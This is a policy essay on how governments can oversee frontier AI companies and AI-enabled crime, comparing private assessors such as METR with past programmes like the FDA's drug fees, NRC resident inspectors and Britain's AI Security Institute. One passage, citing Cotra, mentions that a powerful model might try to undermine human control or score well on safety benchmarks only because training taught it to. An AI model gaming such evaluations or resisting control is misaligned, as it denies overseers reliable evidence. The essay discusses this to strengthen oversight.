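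If the companies arrange the audits themselves, they will choose the auditors and probably pay some of them. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says its four assessors already fulfil its commitments under the accord. If the White House accepts that claim, the terms in the table, including what an auditor can publish and what a company can remove, may become the model for other companies.

### Private oversight and the credit-rating agencies

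Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed licensed private regulators. Part of the argument for them is that they could pay staff better and adapt faster than governments. Companies may also show a private assessor secrets that they would hesitate to give a government.

A California bill, SB-813, would have put a similar idea into law. The state attorney general would have licensed private organisations to set standards for AI developers. Developers that met the standards would have gained protection from lawsuits over harm their systems caused. Legislators held the bill in committee in 2025, but its supporters intend to try again, according to *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, an article in The Dispatch by AI policy researcher Anton Leicht.

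Leicht compares these organisations to credit-rating agencies, private companies that judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave high ratings to bundles of very risky home loans. The banks that sold the bundles chose the agency and paid for the rating, so a strict agency risked losing business to a lenient one. Investors and regulators relied on the ratings, and serious scrutiny came only after the crash.

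A company that chooses its own assessor can get a misleading result even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a model is unsafe, and any competent assessor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing it. If a regulator assigns one assessor, the model passes 20% of the time. If the company can privately ask three assessors who make independent mistakes, then publish only the best result, the chance rises to 49%. Pooled funding, which Anthropic favours, would remove the pressure to please a paying client but would not stop companies from choosing among results in this way. A regulator would have to assign the assessors or require companies to publish every result.

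The comparison fits Accenture better than METR, which takes no fee. But METR depends on access that a company can withdraw. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Accountants would generally have to step aside if they had dated or lived with the people they were auditing.

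If METR lost access, it could still test some models after release, as it already does without the developer's involvement. But it could no longer examine what the company does before release, which is the main reason for having assessors inside the company.

The critics' case depends partly on what people expect from an assessor. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, but a regulator could act on such information. Relying on assessors becomes risky if a government treats their approval as a reason not to check for itself, much as regulators relied on credit ratings. A liability shield like the one in SB-813 would increase this risk, because a lenient assessment would then protect the company in court.

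Checking an assessor of AI systems is harder than checking an accountant, because accountants apply rules that other accountants know. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on a safety benchmark only because its training taught it to do well on that benchmark. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about the same evidence and have no standard for deciding who is right.

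A regulator can still check part of an assessment without repeating all of it. Suppose an assessor submits 100 test results, five of them faulty. If the regulator reruns 20 of the tests at random and can recognise a faulty result, it has about a 68% chance of finding at least one. It needs enough staff and computing power to rerun a fifth of the tests, and access to the model and the unredacted results. A voluntary agreement between a company and an assessor may not give the regulator that access.

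The regulator's experts should also be independent of the assessor, which may be difficult in such a small field. METR provides technical assistance to the EU AI Office and works with the UK AI Security Institute. This is an inexpensive way for officials to learn, but if METR reported on a company the AI Office regulates, the office would need advice from someone else to judge the report.

Leicht is more worried that private oversight will weaken the state. If officials no longer have to understand the technology, they have less reason to keep experts on staff or stay in touch with industry. A private assessor also has no legal power to stop a dangerous release. He accepts private oversight only if governments expand their own expertise at the same time.

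### AI tools for investigators and regulators

Public agencies are also using AI to do more with the people they have. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). A survey by Congress's auditor in 2022 found just over 1,200, including planned uses. Caputo points out that the government is cutting its expert workforce while it adopts these tools.

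Regulators use some tools to decide what to investigate. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) describes two at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets. One compares new company filings with past cases to flag possible misconduct. The other looks for insider trading by comparing the behaviour of traders who made money with that of traders who lost it.

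The Environmental Protection Agency and the University of Chicago tested a similar tool, which chooses which facilities to inspect for breaches of hazardous waste law. It improved detection of violations by 47%. If inspectors had found violations at 30 of every 100 sites without the tool, they would find them at about 44 with it. To find that many without it, the agency would have needed almost 50% more inspectors.

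This was a trial at one agency, in a field with years of inspection records. Regulators of AI companies have few past cases on which to train similar software. A tool trained on old violations may also keep sending inspectors to the same kinds of site and miss new kinds of offence. An agency can detect this by still inspecting some sites at random.

For police, the most useful tools sort the files on seized devices. OpenAI estimates that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images, which gives a rough idea of how much time police could save. If an officer takes ten seconds to check each flagged image, cutting 10,000 flags to 5,200 would reduce the work from about 28 hours to about 14, or from seven shifts to four under the national four-hour limit on grading. But the estimate is based on images that users uploaded to OpenAI, and a suspect's laptop may contain a very different mix.

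A tool can also create more work than it saves, as Meta's automated reports did for some American detectives. So whether a sorting tool helps depends on how long people take to check its mistakes.

A missed file matters more when police are trying to identify victims than when they are trying to charge a suspect. Suppose software finds 95% of the abuse images on a laptop that holds 1,000. The 950 it finds are easily enough to charge the owner. But a child who appears in only one image has a 5% chance of being missed, and police might never learn that she exists. A force could reasonably use the software's first results to make an arrest, then have people search the remaining files for victims.

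Legal restrictions on data make such tools slower to adopt. A force cannot upload seized abuse images to an ordinary commercial AI service, because the service would hold illegal material. The software has to run on secure computers that the force controls, which may be too old or too few.

Buying a tool takes expertise as well. A supplier may update the model three months after a force has tested it, and the test results may no longer apply. Caputo proposes a rule for deciding when an update changes an agency's decisions enough to require a new legal procedure. A police contract could require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the tested version available, but someone at the force has to know to ask for this.

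### The civil-liberties objection

Police officers' limited time has always protected privacy to some extent. A detective who can get through only a few thousand messages a week has to choose which ones to read. Software that can search everything on 100 phones in an afternoon removes that limit, including for phones that belong to witnesses and victims, so civil-liberties groups have reason to worry even about tools that work perfectly.

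Another objection is that errors can affect groups in different ways. Karanicolas describes COMPAS, software that courts in several American states used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The software company's own audits found it roughly equally accurate for Black and white defendants. But a 2016 investigation found that it tended to overstate the risk from Black defendants and understate the risk from white ones.

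The audit could miss this. For example, software might assess 100 people in each of two groups and get 30 wrong in both, making it 70% accurate for each. But if it wrongly labels 20 people dangerous and 10 safe in the first group, and 10 dangerous and 20 safe in the second, people in the first group are twice as likely to be wrongly labelled dangerous.

People also need a way to challenge a computer's decision. In Arkansas and Idaho, software that allocated public health care drastically cut services for housebound patients. Officials did not act on early complaints, and the problems came to light only when civil-liberties and legal aid lawyers sued. Someone whom software has marked as a suspect may not know there is a decision to challenge.

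Karanicolas argues that enforcement agencies should sometimes accept less efficiency to keep public trust, because they depend on most people obeying the law voluntarily. He says they should consult the public about AI tools and be willing to stop using them.

Caputo thinks AI can make government easier to oversee if agencies document it properly. He proposes that agencies keep a dossier on every AI system they use, recording its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards for accuracy and fairness. One audit can support many decisions, so an audit that takes 500 hours adds only three minutes per case if it covers 10,000 cases.

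A good dossier would have given outsiders a chance to spot the pattern in COMPAS's errors, but it would not stop accurate software from searching too much. To prevent that, a judge has to limit which data the police may search, and someone has to check the software's logs to see whether the police complied. That person needs to understand the logs and should not answer to the officer who ran the search.

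### What officials still have to do themselves

A government that relies on outside testers for image models needs a few people who can judge whether the testers' methods resemble what offenders do, and who can repeat some of the tests. It also needs police who can investigate models that nobody has tested. Compulsory testing would require more staff, because someone would have to find the companies that skipped it.

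To oversee frontier AI companies, a regulator needs at least a team that can read an assessor's full report and rerun part of it. The team also needs a legal right to the evidence and the authority to act on what it finds. If it has to rely on the company's summary, it can't tell whether the assessor was careful or lenient.

AI tools can reduce the number of people an agency needs to sort files or choose inspections, but the agency still needs someone to test each tool on the kinds of cases the agency handles. Police forces also need an examiner who can explain a tool's results in court and admit how often it is wrong.

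These jobs may need few people, but they are hard to fill because they take experience. Examiners usually learn to recognise a bad result by doing hundreds of routine examinations. An agency that hands all its routine work to contractors or software may save money for several years, then have nobody ready to replace the experts who check that work.

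## How have governments built such capacity before?

Governments have built up technical staff before, to investigate online child abuse, test DNA, review new drugs and inspect nuclear plants. Most of the programmes described here still exist. Programmes that fail early leave few audits or evaluations behind, so this sample overrepresents successes. Including Britain's National Hi-Tech Crime Unit, which the government dissolved after five years, partly corrects for this.

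### From ten grants to a national network

The ICAC task forces started small in 1998, when the US Justice Department divided $2.4 million among ten law enforcement agencies, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces*. The programme began because more children were going online, abuse images were spreading, and local police needed help to respond, not because of any single scandal.

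Congress paid for the task forces through its annual budget, and existing agencies spent the money on staff, training and equipment. The first ten task forces began work in spring 1999, and 30 were running by September 2001, according to *The Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force Program* from OJJDP, the Justice Department office that manages the grants. Agencies too small to form a task force could become "satellites", which received equipment and training if they followed common standards, completed a course for unit commanders and acted on tips from the network. One training provider took a mobile computer laboratory around the country for week-long courses.

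Thirteen more grants, totaling just over $3 million, gave every state a task force in 2007, according to Government Technology's *Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces Now in All 50 States*. Reaching all 50 states had taken about nine years.

Funding for the task forces grew less steadily than their number. It rose from $12.4 million in 2003 to $16.9 million in 2008, jumped to $75 million in 2009 while Congress was spending heavily to fight the recession, and fell to $30 million the next year (OJJDP's *Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force Program*). Task forces made about 2,100 arrests in fiscal year 2006 and 5,300 in 2010, according to GAO's *Combating Child Pornography* (2011). The extra money probably helped, but nobody compared task forces that received more with those that received less.

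Later figures are harder to interpret. OJJDP reports that the task forces carried out about 54,000 investigations in 2015 and 203,000 in 2024, while arrests rose from 8,500 to 12,600. Arrests per 100 investigations fell from about 16 to six. Investigators may have become less effective, but the rate would also fall if officers opened and quickly closed many more cases based on weak tips.

Some of the programme's problems already existed in 2011, when federal forensic laboratories had backlogs and police told GAO that CyberTipline reports could contain out-of-date information or no image. In 2008 Congress had ordered the Justice Department to set up a national data system, partly to stop two agencies from unknowingly pursuing the same suspect. Three years later the department was still studying what the system needed to do. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in February 2025 would have made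 the system optional.

*A National Evaluation of Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force Training* (Boal, Russo and colleagues, 2023), the first evaluation of the training, came out 25 years after the programme began. It found that trainees and their commanders rated the courses highly, but it did not compare trained officers with untrained ones, so the ratings do not show that training led to more solved cases. The training was cheap, at about $800 a trainee in the second year of the study and $550 in the third, when most courses were online. More than half the courses were basic, and only 16% were advanced.

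### A school for local police and prosecutors

The National Computer Forensics Institute in Hoover, Alabama, began as a local idea. Around 2003, Randy Hillman, who ran the association of Alabama's district attorneys, was helping the US Secret Service open four forensic laboratories in the state when he realised that nobody in the country specialised in training local police, prosecutors and judges to handle digital evidence. *National Computer Forensics Institute* (Page, 2009), written by the institute's deputy director, describes how Alabama provided the building and the Secret Service ran the school with federal and state partners.

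Officials announced the National Computer Forensic Institute in March 2007 (U.S. Secret Service, *National Computer Forensic Institute Unveiled*, 2007), and it opened 14 months later. By late 2009 it had trained more than 600 people from 49 states, including 120 prosecutors. The prosecutors took a computer apart, learned how a forensic examination works and then discussed how to present the evidence in court.

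Trainees and their employers paid nothing, not even for travel and hotels, and investigators went home with the equipment and software they needed to use their new skills.

The National Computer Forensics Institute trained almost 4,300 people in fiscal year 2022 and then opened a seventh classroom to train another 1,000 to 1,500 a year (Village Living's *National Computer Forensics Institute expands in Hoover*). The institute says it still receives many more nominations than it has places. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, so at 4,300 places a year, training one person from each would take more than four years, even if no graduate ever left.

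Some graduates will leave, because learning to examine phones makes officers more attractive to private firms and the institute cannot raise their salaries. The number of people trained is therefore a poor guide to how many still do the work five years later.

### More DNA tests and a longer queue

Federal money increased the output of American crime laboratories, but their backlog still grew. In the early 2000s, untested evidence from rape cases was a public scandal. From 2004 the Justice Department awarded states and cities nearly $1 billion to expand their DNA laboratories and reduce backlogs. The laboratories completed more requests each year, yet the number not finished within 30 days rose from about 91,000 in 2011 to 169,000 in 2017, according to GAO's *DNA Evidence* (2019).

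Demand for DNA testing rose for several reasons. Scientists learned to get a DNA profile from the traces a person leaves by touching something, so police could submit objects that had once been useless as evidence. Detectives also reopened old cases. By September 2018 at least 27 states required police to submit rape kits for testing, and most of those laws were less than five years old.

Faster laboratories also attracted more work, as a faster phone-examination unit might. The extra tests could still help solve crimes, but the Justice Department had little basis for showing that the grants had succeeded, because its documents defined "capacity enhancement" in different ways and its performance measures lacked clear targets.

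There were also large differences between grant recipients that the national total does not show. Of the 82 recipients with complete records, 22 reduced their backlogs between 2011 and 2017. Average waits in 2017 ranged from 20 to 580 days.

Tennessee hired 50 more forensic scientists over four years. The wait for tests in sexual assault cases fell from a peak of 45 weeks in 2022 to 17 weeks in January 2025. Over roughly the same period, the wait for tests on biological evidence from other violent crimes rose from 25 weeks to 38, and the wait for firearms tests rose from 42 weeks to 67, according to Forensic Magazine's *Report Stresses Need for More Crime Labs as Demand Climbs*. The state had put sexual assault kits first, so some of the improvement probably came from making other victims wait longer.

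Connecticut's crime laboratory lost its accreditation in 2011 and faced a backlog of 12,000 cases, with waits of up to two and a half years by 2013. By 2025 the average wait was 20 days, and about 60 for computer crimes, according to Hernández in *Forensic crime labs are buckling as new technology increases demand*. The laboratory's director credits its staff. Without figures on hiring and spending, other states cannot tell how much of this improvement they could achieve with more money.

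A laboratory can also lose its capacity quickly. Colorado prosecutors charged a DNA scientist with manipulating results over a 30-year career. The scandal worsened an existing staff shortage, and by June 2025 processing a rape kit took an average of 570 days. The state sent more than 1,000 kits to private laboratories to catch up.

Federal support has proved hard to cut. For fiscal year 2026 the administration asked for $10 million for a second forensic grant programme, down from $35 million, but Congress provided $32 million (CFSO's *Budget Brief*). CFSO lobbies for public laboratories, which exist in every state.

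### Drug companies pay for their reviewers

In the United States a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. By the early 1990s companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, were complaining that approval took too long. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies a fee for each application and yearly fees for factories and products. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews.

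The FDA used the fees to hire, and its drug review staff grew from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,346 in 2000, according to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002). The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 18 in 1995 and 14 in 2001. For drugs that promised a significant medical advance, it fell from 21 months to about six.

Whether fees caused the improvement is less certain. Researchers at Michigan and Harvard found that the fee programme had no effect on approval times, as reported in Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003). Both findings could be right if approval times depend on the number of reviewers and not on who pays them. The same staff, paid by taxpayers, might have worked just as fast, but Congress had not provided the money.

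Congress also tried to ensure that the fees added to ordinary funding for drug reviews rather than replacing it. The FDA could collect fees only if it kept spending as much of its ordinary budget on drug reviews as it had in 1992, adjusted for inflation. This protected drug reviews but left less money for the rest of the agency, because the FDA could not calculate its spending exactly until the year ended and so overspent on reviews to be safe. It also had to find money for pay rises that Congress had ordered but not funded.

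| FDA staff (full-time equivalents) | 1992 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and biological product reviews | 1,277 | 2,346 |
| Everything else | 7,736 | 6,571 |
| Total | 9,013 | 8,917 |

The agency as a whole did not grow. It inspected fewer medical device makers and stopped routinely inspecting makers of lower-risk devices. A digital regulator that charged AI companies for one kind of work could weaken its other work in the same way.

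Deadlines also changed how reviewers behaved. The FDA could meet a deadline by telling a company what it still had to fix, which ended one round of review and started another. The agency approved 54% of standard applications in the first round in 1998, but 37% in 2001. Reviewers had heavier workloads and less time for training, and turnover in most of their scientific occupations was higher than at other federal health agencies.

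Critics feared that faster reviews would let more dangerous drugs through. Safety problems led to the withdrawal of 3.10% of drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after. The FDA said this was no real increase, and too few drugs were withdrawn to settle the matter.

Critics also say the FDA came to depend on the companies it regulates. By 2006 fees provided 42.5% of its drug centre's budget, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Most of the centre's growth had gone into faster reviews and related work, and limited resources could make it harder to detect the risks of new drugs. Michael Carome of the consumer group Public Citizen said the system had tilted the agency towards industry's interests. David Kessler, who led the FDA when the fees began, thought it was stronger "on balance" but warned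 of "subtle biases", according to POGO's *FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached*.

Companies negotiate the terms of the fee programme about every five years. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that in February 2026 their representatives asked why the payroll charged to the programme had risen in a year of large layoffs. The FDA said severance payments were part of the reason, so company fees had helped pay for reviewers to leave. The fees end in September 2027 unless Congress renews them, according to the FDA's *PDUFA VIII*.

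Drug companies accepted the fees because they wanted quicker permission to sell their drugs. AI companies generally do not need permission to release a model, so they would gain little from a better-staffed regulator and have more reason to resist paying for one.

### Inspectors with an office in the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once relied on inspectors who visited power plants from regional offices. It began stationing inspectors permanently at plants in 1978. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, it extended this to every operating plant over the next few years. Each site now normally has at least two inspectors.

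Federal rules require nuclear plants to give inspectors office space and let them go anywhere a regular employee could, subject to safety and security checks. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. A nuclear company cannot withdraw an inspector's access, whereas Anthropic gives METR's researchers employee-like access by agreement.

Plant operators have paid most of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) costs through compulsory fees since the early 1990s. They do not negotiate inspection deadlines in return, so the fees are less likely to influence inspectors' work. Inspectors can still grow too close to the people they see every day, so the NRC moves them to another site after at most seven years. New inspectors usually need about two years to qualify.

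American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after Three Mile Island. Resident inspectors may have contributed, but operators also retrained their staff, redesigned control rooms and set up an industry body to inspect one another's plants. Every site received resident inspectors within a few years, so there was no group of plants without them for comparison.

Inspectors who are on site every day can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Signs of the leak had been accumulating for years, and on-site inspectors had seen some of them without recognising how serious they were. An assessor based at an AI company could make the same mistake, particularly because there is less agreement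 in AI about what the warning signs are.

### Hiring from AI companies

Britain built its AI Security Institute faster than any of the American programmes. The success of ChatGPT and warnings from prominent researchers alarmed ministers in early 2023, although there had been no AI disaster. They promised £100 million for a taskforce and chose a technology investor, Ian Hogarth, to lead it. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025.

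The institute advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, well above ordinary civil service pay for similar seniority but less than leading AI companies offered. Early recruits included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Besides their salary, they could expect to test models from several companies, influence government policy and work with other specialists.

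By August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. That is roughly £264,000 per person, including spending on computing and outside research. At the same rate, 2,000 police examiners would cost over £500 million a year, close to the policing minister's estimate for all forensics.

Companies voluntarily let the institute test their models. Several promised access at the government's AI summit in November 2023, but by the following spring some had still not allowed tests before release. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published results from testing new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release. Developers have fixed some of the weaknesses the institute's testers found. No independent study has measured how much harm this prevented.

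The institute cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine a company. This may have made companies more willing to cooperate, since they could show the institute's staff a flaw without risking a penalty. But a company can also refuse the test most likely to embarrass it. The EU, by contrast, has strong powers but few specialists.

When ministers renamed the institute, they also shifted some of its priorities towards crime and national security. The institute formed a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including the creation of child abuse images. Police forces may benefit from the team's research, but the team does not investigate individual suspects or examine their phones.

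### A unit that lasted five years

The National Hi-Tech Crime Unit opened in April 2001. The Home Office had promised about £25 million over three years for the unit and for computer crime work in local forces. A few dozen officers from the police, customs and other agencies investigated serious online crime, and companies reluctant to go to their local police station could report attacks to the unit.

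The unit got results within a few years. In 2004 it helped Russian police arrest members of a gang that had knocked British betting websites offline and demanded money to stop. Local detectives would have struggled to trace the gang, let alone arrange arrests in Russia.

In April 2006 the government merged the unit into the new Serious Organised Crime Agency. Some staff stayed, and the agency continued to investigate online crime, but it concentrated on major organised criminals. Companies and police forces lost the unit they knew how to contact, and businesses with smaller cases had to go back to local forces, which often lacked the skills to handle them.

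Police chiefs and businesses spent the next two years asking for a replacement. In 2008 the Home Office and the Metropolitan Police agreed to fund a new Police Central e-Crime Unit, at first with about £7 million over three years. In 2013 another reorganisation merged that unit with the Serious Organised Crime Agency's online crime team. The merged team became the National Cyber Crime Unit, part of the new National Crime Agency and the third national cybercrime unit Britain had set up in 12 years.

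The first unit closed because ministers wanted one large agency for organised crime, not because its officers had failed. The merger weakened the specialists' contacts and identity. Public accounts do not fully record where the unit's officers went, so the loss of expertise is harder to measure than the loss of a place to report crimes.

### Which conditions mattered?

The table tests five common explanations for success. "Protected money" means funding that another part of government cannot easily take, and "special pay" means pay that was outside normal scales when the programme began.

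| Programme | Crisis | Protected money | Special pay | Shared national service | Right of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAC task forces | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Forensics institute | No | No | No | Yes | Not needed |
| DNA grants | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Not needed |
| FDA drug fees | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear inspectors | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |
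| AI Security Institute | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hi-Tech Crime Unit | No | For three years | No | Yes | Partly |

A crisis can speed up the building of capacity, as Three Mile Island did, but the task forces and the forensics institute grew without one. The most common feature of the programmes that lasted is a shared national service. The Hi-Tech Crime Unit had this feature too and did not last, so a shared service is not enough on its own.

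Legally protected funding helped the FDA hire quickly and has supported nuclear inspectors for decades. It did not prevent layoffs at the FDA in 2025, because the government can dismiss staff even when a company is paying for them. The task forces lasted for more than 25 years on money that Congress had to approve each year, which suggests that political support can substitute for legal protection.

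That support may be the condition missing from the usual list. Every state has a task force and a crime laboratory, so nearly every member of Congress represents people who would notice a cut. Drug companies want quick reviews. Businesses supported the Hi-Tech Crime Unit, but they could not stop its merger and needed two years to win a replacement. This explanation is appealing partly because it fits programmes whose survival is already known. A fairer test would follow every technical unit that governments founded in a given year, including the forgotten ones.

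Only one of these programmes offered special pay, and its absence caused different problems in the others. Some DNA laboratories lost analysts to better-paid private and federal jobs. Nuclear inspectors are an exception, perhaps because fewer employers compete for people who can inspect reactors. AI specialists get many more job offers than nuclear inspectors do.

A right of access matters most when the company holds the evidence. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if a company withholds its trial results, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors can enter a nuclear plant, but the AI Security Institute has to ask companies for access. Access to a company's offices would make little difference to a police examiner who already has the suspect's phone.

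### Thousands of investigators or a few hundred specialists

The task forces and the forensics institute are the better models for local police. They spread basic skills across existing agencies, give small forces equipment they could not choose well on their own, and share the cost of developing courses. A force can keep most of its pay scales and management as they are.

Training would be a small part of the cost. England and Wales might need about 2,070 online child abuse investigators, and sending each of them on one American-style course at $800 would cost about $1.7 million. The courses that Boal and colleagues studied lasted two and a half days on average, so the training would also take about 5,200 working days, or roughly a year's work for 24 officers. Forces would still have to pay for more investigators and examiners, which would cost far more than the training and recur every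 year.

Special pay is much easier to afford for a small group. An extra £50,000 a year for 200 frontier AI specialists would cost £10 million, before pensions and tax. An extra £20,000 for 2,070 police investigators would cost £41 million, which is more than the annual average of the government's £115 million in funding for police AI.

The closest model for frontier AI would combine the AI Security Institute's recruitment with the NRC's right of access. Two inspectors at each of six companies would be only 12 people. But a nuclear inspector who finds a strange crack can call on metallurgists and engineers elsewhere in the NRC, and an inspector at an AI company would need similar help with cyberattacks, biology and model training. An institute of a few hundred people could provide that help. The inspectors would also need to rotate between companies, because friendships and future job offers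 are hard to avoid in a small field.

### Can governments build fast enough?

| Programme | First results or work | Later scale |
|---|---|---|
| ICAC task forces | About a year after the first grants | Every state after nine years |
| Forensics institute | Opened 14 months after the announcement | Almost 4,300 trainees a year after 14 years |
| FDA drug fees | Standard approvals a third faster after three years | About 1,070 more reviewers after eight years |
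| Nuclear inspectors | First inspectors at plants in 1978 | Every operating plant within a few years |
| AI Security Institute | First published model tests after about a year | About 250 staff after two years |

Criminal uses of AI can grow faster than any of these programmes did. The IWF went from finding a handful of AI-generated abuse videos to finding thousands within a year, less time than the forensics institute took to open. If caseloads doubled every year, a government that took three years to train enough staff for today's cases would then face eight times as many.

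The comparison is less discouraging for skills that stay useful for years. An officer trained ten years ago to secure a phone, trace payments and request account records still needs those skills in a deepfake case. A long programme can teach them to thousands of people and add short updates when offenders change their tools.

Knowledge of a particular model or detector goes out of date much faster. If a regulator spent two years qualifying someone to test frontier models, as the NRC does with inspectors, companies might already have replaced the models that person had learned about. Britain avoided most of that delay by hiring people who had recently built such models. This works only while the institute can keep recruiting, because people who leave industry gradually lose touch with what companies are doing internally.

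Governments can also shorten the wait by starting before cases arrive, as Britain did with Ofcom. The forensics institute began with four state laboratories and people who already knew one another. Keeping a small team through quiet years lets a government expand it in a crisis, rather than having to find people, rebuild contacts and write courses again.
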